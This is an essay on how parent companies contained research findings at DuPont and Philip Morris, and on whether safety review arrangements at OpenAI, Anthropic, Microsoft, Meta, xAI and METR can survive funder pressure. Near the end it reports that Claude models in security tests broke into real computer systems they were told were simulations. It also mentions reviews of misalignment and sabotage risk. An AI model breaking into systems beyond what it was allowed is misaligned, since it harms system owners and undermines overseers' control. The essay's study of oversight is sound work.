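In September 1983 DeNoble's managers considered moving the acetaldehyde work out of the company's laboratories in Virginia. They discussed sending him and Mele to Switzerland or setting them up at a university. They also suggested dismissing the two researchers so that they could start an independent lab and continue the work under contract. DeNoble was told that the research was sensitive and that the company did not want people to misinterpret it if it became public.

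Philip Morris already owned a lab abroad for sensitive work. In 1969 Helmut Wakeham, a vice-president, proposed a biological research centre, arguing that the company had to know more about its products than anyone else. The chairman, Joseph Cullman, had serious reservations but accepted research under contract in Europe. When INBIFO, a research institute in Cologne, came up for sale in 1970, Wakeham recommended it as a place to do things the company was reluctant to do in the United States. Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary to avoid exposing its involvement.

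This distance did not make INBIFO's scientists independent, because only Philip Morris could authorise their studies. Results reached the company through Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor who was officially a consultant to the Swiss subsidiary. Samples also went through Switzerland, and in 1977 a Philip Morris executive rebuked a researcher who had suggested posting some directly to Cologne, writing that the company had gone to great pains to avoid written contact. According to California Healthline's *Philip Morris ‘Secretly’ Conducted Studies on Effects of Cigarette Smoking, Witness Testifies*, William Farone, a former research manager, later testified that Philip Morris used dummy addresses and destroyed documents to keep the results from courts and the US government.

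INBIFO's most important work was on sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning end of a cigarette and reaches people nearby. In 1982 INBIFO's scientists compared it with the mainstream smoke that smokers inhale. Rats exposed to sidestream smoke were still wheezing the next morning, while those exposed to mainstream smoke had recovered. According to the findings quoted in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, mainstream smoke would have had to be about three times as concentrated to produce similar reactions.

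Between 1981 and 1989 INBIFO produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke, but it seems to have published no paper on the subject until 1994. Meanwhile, the industry denied that breathing other people's smoke was harmful.

Secrecy may even have made INBIFO's reports more candid, since its scientists could describe a hazard without embarrassing their owner. For a similar reason, American drug rules exempt a quality unit's notes from routine inspection, but they do not let a company hide the study itself from the regulator. Philip Morris received candid findings and did not have to share them with anyone who might act on them.

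### Warnings that never reach a court

Almost everything outsiders know about the PFOA and nicotine findings comes from lawsuits and official investigations. These sources overrepresent companies that ignored warnings, because when a company heeds a warning, usually nobody is injured or has a reason to sue.

Suppose a lab warns its parent about 100 products, and the parent acts on 90 of the warnings. The other ten products injure people, and lawyers obtain the papers on five of them. A historian working only from court records would find five warnings, all ignored. If the parent had ignored all 100, there would probably be more court cases, but every warning the historian found would still have been ignored. The share of ignored warnings in court records is therefore almost useless for estimating how often labs succeed.

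Company publicity has the opposite bias, which is why DuPont's brochure mentions the flame retardant but not PFOA. Haskell had issued more than 10,000 reports by about 1980 and was testing about 700 substances a year. Some of those reports must have led managers to change or abandon products without any public dispute. Hagley's collection of Haskell records fills only about five feet of shelving, so it probably contains a small fraction of the reports.

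The tobacco archives are less selective, because legal settlements forced companies to release millions of pages, including routine ones. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's documents, began with searches that returned more than 40,000 results. Researchers could search the same archives for warnings that Philip Morris heeded, but they would still be studying a company that people had strong reasons to sue.

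### From finding to silence

Court records are much better evidence of how a company can contain a finding than of how often companies do it.

| Finding | Limit on circulation | Business decision | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-naphthylamine causes bladder tumours in dogs | DuPont obstructed publication, but the results appeared in 1938 | Kept using it until 1955 | DuPont dismissed Hueper in 1937 |
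| PFOA is toxic to animals and has reached tap water | DuPont kept important results from the public and the EPA | Kept using it for decades | No known dismissals at Haskell over PFOA |
| Rats press a lever for nicotine | Philip Morris restricted reports and withdrew the paper | Kept selling cigarettes and closed the lab | DeNoble and Mele lost their lab in 1984 |
| Sidestream smoke is more toxic than mainstream smoke | INBIFO sent its reports to Philip Morris through a go-between | Went on disputing the danger of passive smoking | INBIFO kept working |

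In these four cases, the researchers who lost their positions had tried to publish. A lab could find a hazard and stay open, and Philip Morris was planning to expand DeNoble's lab a few months before closing it. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a parent company may tolerate or even value alarming research as long as the company controls who reads it.

This control matters because these labs could only warn, and their parents decided whom they could warn. Google DeepMind's researchers also need permission to publish, although nobody has shown that Google used this to hide a comparable danger. At DuPont and Philip Morris, outsiders eventually obtained the findings through the courts or Congress. DuPont's 1984 water tests took 17 years to reach the EPA through Bilott, and it took 11 years for DeNoble to describe his withdrawn paper to Congress. A law that made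 confidentiality agreements unenforceable for evidence of a serious hazard would have let him publish in 1984, though it would not have kept his lab open.

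## Which arrangements at other AI companies could survive pressure from their funders?

DuPont's and Philip Morris's scientists could only warn their employers. Several AI companies have gone further by giving a committee, a trust or an outside group some say over safety. OpenAI has the strongest arrangement on paper, because a committee of the non-profit that controls it can stop a release, and California's attorney general can go to court to protect that power. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's directors, but it does not review products. Neither body is publicly known to have blocked a valuable release.

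The table covers five other arrangements. Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. FAIR is Meta's research lab, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, designed a review body that Google never adopted. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and checks companies' claims about them.

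| Arrangement | Who appoints and removes the reviewers? | Who pays them, and for how long? | Is their refusal binding? | What follows if it is overridden? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Presumably Microsoft and OpenAI | The two companies; no published term | Apparently meant to be | No known penalty | Either company, if their contract allows it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI supplies resources until the Foundation agrees to stop | Yes | Breach of a contract; the Foundation can replace the company's directors | The Foundation and the attorneys general |
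| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | Presumably Anthropic; no published term | No veto over releases, but it can replace a board majority | Founders and employees together can reportedly overrule it | Anthropic and some of its stockholders |
| Meta's FAIR | Meta's managers | Meta, budget by budget | No | Nothing | Nobody outside Meta |
| xAI | SpaceX's managers | SpaceX, budget by budget | No known right to refuse | Nothing | Nobody outside SpaceX |
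| Turner's proposed body | Google's chief scientist | Google, with a budget guarantee Google could withdraw | Only on changes to monitoring | A written explanation and a yearly count for AI staff | Nobody outside Google |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR | Mainly donors | No | METR can publish its disagreement | Nobody; Anthropic can end METR's access |

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had set up the joint board's processes in 2021. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. The board used this process on several models, including GPT-4.

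But Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, so the account probably rests on more than one person's memory.

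If the account is right, Microsoft could launch without winning a vote on the joint board because it already had a copy of the model and a search engine to run it in. A joint board can bind a partner in that position only if the partner gets the model after the review, or if the contract makes an early launch very expensive. OpenAI could have insisted on either, but it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. There is no public sign that Microsoft paid any penalty, and it is unclear whether the board still operates.

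### Microsoft's part in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit directors had a much stronger right than the joint board, and used it to dismiss Sam Altman. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, which describes Microsoft as OpenAI's 49 per cent owner, reports that he returned four days later, after a backlash from Microsoft and a letter from staff.

Microsoft had no vote on the non-profit's board and could not legally reverse Altman's dismissal, but it offered to hire him and the employees who wanted to follow him. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Staff who leave an AI lab normally lose their salaries and their access to chips, and Microsoft offered to replace both. The directors could have kept formal authority over OpenAI while most of its work continued at Microsoft.

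A funder can therefore defeat a safety board without owning a single voting share, provided it can rebuild the company somewhere else.

### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed a revised version, subject to conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation.

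The conditions let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the same information as its directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.

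The California Attorney General (2025) put similar terms into a signed memorandum, along with others that make those terms harder to escape. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety, which is the kind of right DeepMind's founders wanted an outsider to hold. A court in San Francisco settles disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone.

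Suppose the committee refuses to clear the faulty AI assistant from the earlier example. If the company's directors launch it anyway to collect the $3 billion, they break the contract. The Foundation can dismiss them, since it alone appoints and removes the company's directors. If the Foundation's board sides with the company and decides to weaken the committee, it must first tell California's attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

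The Foundation's board could also get around the committee less visibly, by replacing two stubborn members with more agreeable ones and leaving the committee's written powers unchanged. California's memorandum requires notice before any material change to the committee's authority, but it has no rule about replacing members. Delaware requires advance notice of significant changes in governance, which might cover replacements, though a routine change of membership may not count as significant. California's memorandum also does not require anyone to report that a refusal was overruled. The attorney general's staff might hear about it at their quarterly meetings with the company's senior managers, which could be weeks after the launch.

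The overlap between the two boards makes this more worrying. The conditions required only two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find the second. The others can serve on both. They must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but a director who approved a launch date on one board may find it hard to reassess the risk with fresh eyes on the other.

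The committee's arrangement protects reviewers against budget dependence better than any other in the table. OpenAI must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If they disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. But the Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI. It was to own about a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so a refusal that took $100 billion off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $25 billion.

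Critics disagree about how much the attorneys general achieved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain called the mission requirement critical and welcomed its place in the company's charter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try in 2023, but the outcome supports his pessimism. The new conditions would make it harder for OpenAI to abolish the committee after another walkout, but they would not prevent the walkout itself, and a funder could still offer the staff jobs.

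### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic relies on shares instead of a contract. It gave a special class of stock to a trust of five people who have no financial interest in the company and whose backgrounds are in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power to elect directors was to grow as time passed and the company raised money. The trust has used this power to choose directors including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

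Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, sets out who can vote on what. The filing creates five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Who holds the shares | What the shares control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
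| The founders' company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| Employees | Certain limited matters |
| Public investors | One vote a share on general matters |
| Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing, until they sell to an unrelated buyer |

Funders have little voting power under this structure. A business partner with tens of billions of dollars in non-voting stock cannot remove a trustee or a director. If the partner sells its shares, they normally become voting shares, but the votes belong to the buyer.

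The trust's weakness is that the founders and employees can together overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and that its power will grow once enough founders have left.

If the trustees thought Anthropic's managers were about to launch an unsafe model, they would have no right to refuse the release themselves. They could urge the directors they elected to stop it, and replace any who would not. The new majority could then order the chief executive to wait. If the founders and employees objected, they could presumably vote to override the trust, but organising the vote would take time. The trust could therefore delay the release, as long as somebody told the trustees about the danger early enough.

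Anthropic's employees could vote either way. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trustees. But they also own stock, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly united against a board that had put their company's value at risk.

Outsiders have only limited power to enforce any of this. The original trust agreement let Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing stockholders enforce its terms. Under Delaware law, investors can sue a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose if they hold at least 2 per cent of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $88.91 closing price on 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 shares. Investors who sued would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had made a decision no sensible person could defend. Nobody has publicly tried to overrule the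 trust, and the trust has not publicly removed a director over safety.

### When a supplier is as powerful as an owner

Some of Anthropic's funders have another kind of power because they also supply its computing. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by the investor site Augment from before the filing became public, puts Amazon's reported investment commitment at up to $33 billion and Anthropic's planned spending with Amazon's cloud business at more than $100 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in November. Another $10 billion of financing from Google remained available, subject to conditions. The chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock. It also supplies equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it.

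An owner can replace a lab's directors and have the new ones release a product. A supplier of computing power can only stop supplying it, and only as its contract allows. It cannot sell the lab's model unless it has a copy and the right to use it. A supplier that only rents out chips also has little reason to rush an unsafe launch, since it collects the same rent whether the lab is training a new model or testing an old one. Amazon and Google have more reason to do so, because they hold Anthropic stock and sell access to Claude through their cloud services.

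A threat to cut off supply is more serious when the notice period is short and replacements take a long time to find. Anthropic also rents computing from xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, and an emergency move would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could afford this, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the public offering, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the sale. Finding that many chips in three months would be harder. xAI competes with Anthropic and might gain by cutting it off, but it would be unlikely to do so to make Anthropic release a model sooner.

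Amazon would be much harder to replace. If Amazon threatened not to renew its contracts unless Anthropic released a model on time, and nobody else had enough spare capacity, Anthropic's board would face much the same choice as a subsidiary's board under pressure from its parent company. The same would be true if a financing agreement let the lender withhold money until a product shipped. Microsoft came close to having an owner's power over OpenAI in 2023 because it supplied chips, held rights to OpenAI's technology and offered jobs to its staff.

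Anthropic has divided its work among rival suppliers, which weakens the threat each one poses but doesn't reduce the bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $6.7 billion a month, more than its third-quarter revenue of $5.6 billion a month ($16.8 billion for the quarter).

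That gap may soon close, since Anthropic's revenue had grown 45 per cent in three months. But the gap means the company has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered, and AI companies grow largely by releasing better models. Its managers would therefore feel the financial cost of a long safety delay even if no supplier mentioned the delay.

### Meta and xAI

Neither Meta's research lab, FAIR, nor xAI is known to have the right to stop a release. FAIR, which Meta set up in 2013, was famous for research freedom and published much of its work openly. In 2025 Meta placed it in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founding director, left soon afterwards to start a company.

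This resembles what happened to Bell Labs' researchers after the break-up of AT&T, but it happened faster. FAIR's freedom depended on Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, and FAIR had no formal say over products. Meta has given some outsiders access, taking part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies.

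xAI once had a public purpose in its charter. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, and it had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing the change. No outsider had to consent. SpaceX now owns the company, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and Musk controls SpaceX. A reviewer at xAI who wanted to hold back a model would have to persuade him or the managers he appoints. State and European AI laws still apply, but they do not give that reviewer a veto.

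### Turner's review body

Turner wrote his proposal during the dispute over Google's Pentagon agreement and later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* for any company to use. The proposal sets two standards. The company's AI may not select and engage targets unless a human properly controls each decision to use force. It also may not search bulk data to build profiles of people whom nobody has individually identified as suspects.

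A seven-member body would check contracts against these rules. At least four members would come from AI research or development, two from the teams that sell to or work with governments, and one from outside AI, such as an expert in the law of war. The chief scientist would appoint them for staggered two-year terms and could remove a member only by explaining the decision to the others in writing. Members would spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, and managers could not penalize them for this work.

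Suppose that on Monday, 2 March 2026, the sales team sends the body the complete papers for a contract like the Pentagon's. The body has ten business days, until 16 March, to finish its review. It can extend this by up to ten more business days, to 30 March, by issuing a written hold. If it finds that the contract breaks a rule, it has two business days to tell the chief scientist. The company then cannot sign until the chief scientist or chief executive either orders changes or explains in writing why the contract should go ahead anyway.

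The chief executive could write that explanation the same afternoon, so the body's guaranteed delay is about a month at most. Turner deliberately gave the body no power to block a contract. It has some control over when the month begins, because it must first confirm that the papers are complete, and it decides what counts as complete.

The company would still have to include any override in a yearly count sent to all its AI staff. Anyone assigned to the project could ask whether leadership had overruled a finding and, if it had, refuse to keep working on the project. Aghion and Tirole thought employees should have this sort of protection against offensive orders. At a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers, the right to refuse could matter more than the yearly count.

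The body's one binding power would be a veto over removing or weakening the systems that monitor how a government uses the AI, or the means of suspending the service. Under Turner's design, Google could still have relaxed the model's refusals for the Pentagon through the normal review, but it could not have switched off the monitoring without the body's approval.

Even this power would last only as long as management wanted it to. The company could change the body's mandate after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and listing any unresolved findings. A British parent company needs about as long to remove a subsidiary's director. Turner wanted to prevent Google from dismantling the body quietly, as he thinks it did with its 2018 principles. The notice would probably achieve that, but Google could still dismantle the body openly. Turner also let a large majority of members take their concerns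 to the company's board, but partly as a provision he could give up in negotiations.

Another weakness of the design was that everything depended on the chief scientist. Turner set it up this way because he was counting on Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026. Under the succession clause, the body's chair would then have taken over Dean's role, including the right to appoint members. If Google had adopted the proposal in April, the reviewers might have been choosing their own successors by the autumn, and management would have had a strong reason to give its 30 days' notice.

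Turner also proposed that a company lawyer attend every meeting, so that the company could claim legal privilege over the deliberations and keep them out of court. Members would speak more frankly, and executives would find the proposal easier to accept. But outsiders learned what DuPont and Philip Morris knew largely from papers that courts and investigators obtained. If a company ignored this body and people died, privilege could keep the warning from their families, while the company could still release the papers that helped its case.

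### METR at Anthropic

A company cannot fire outside reviewers, but it decides what they can see. METR relies mainly on donors and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. It worked at Anthropic under several different sets of terms in 2026.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

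The three METR reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method that altered no conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review, but the review cost it no revenue, and a veto over publication would matter most when a review could delay a launch.

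Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting office space and almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team (Akinai, 2026, Nihon Jiji Shimbun). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information, but METR can disclose the removal and say whether the missing material affected the findings.

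METR used this right within three weeks, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to keep secrets from other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

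METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a question that could affect a release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. A review that late cannot delay the model it covers, though it can influence the next model's safeguards.

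Outside review has helped Anthropic find a security incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, had broken into real computer systems that they had been told were simulations. In August, staff gathering records for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might not have looked in the right place without METR's review.

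Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this amounts to a check, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

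Gyges is right that METR has no authority, and METR itself discloses the social ties, but even a reviewer without authority can make some things harder to hide. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. It expected Anthropic to publish a revised text and promised a new review if the changes affected its opinion. Anthropic therefore could not have won METR's approval for one version and published a materially different one without METR saying so. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could say that too, although it would no longer know what was happening inside the company.
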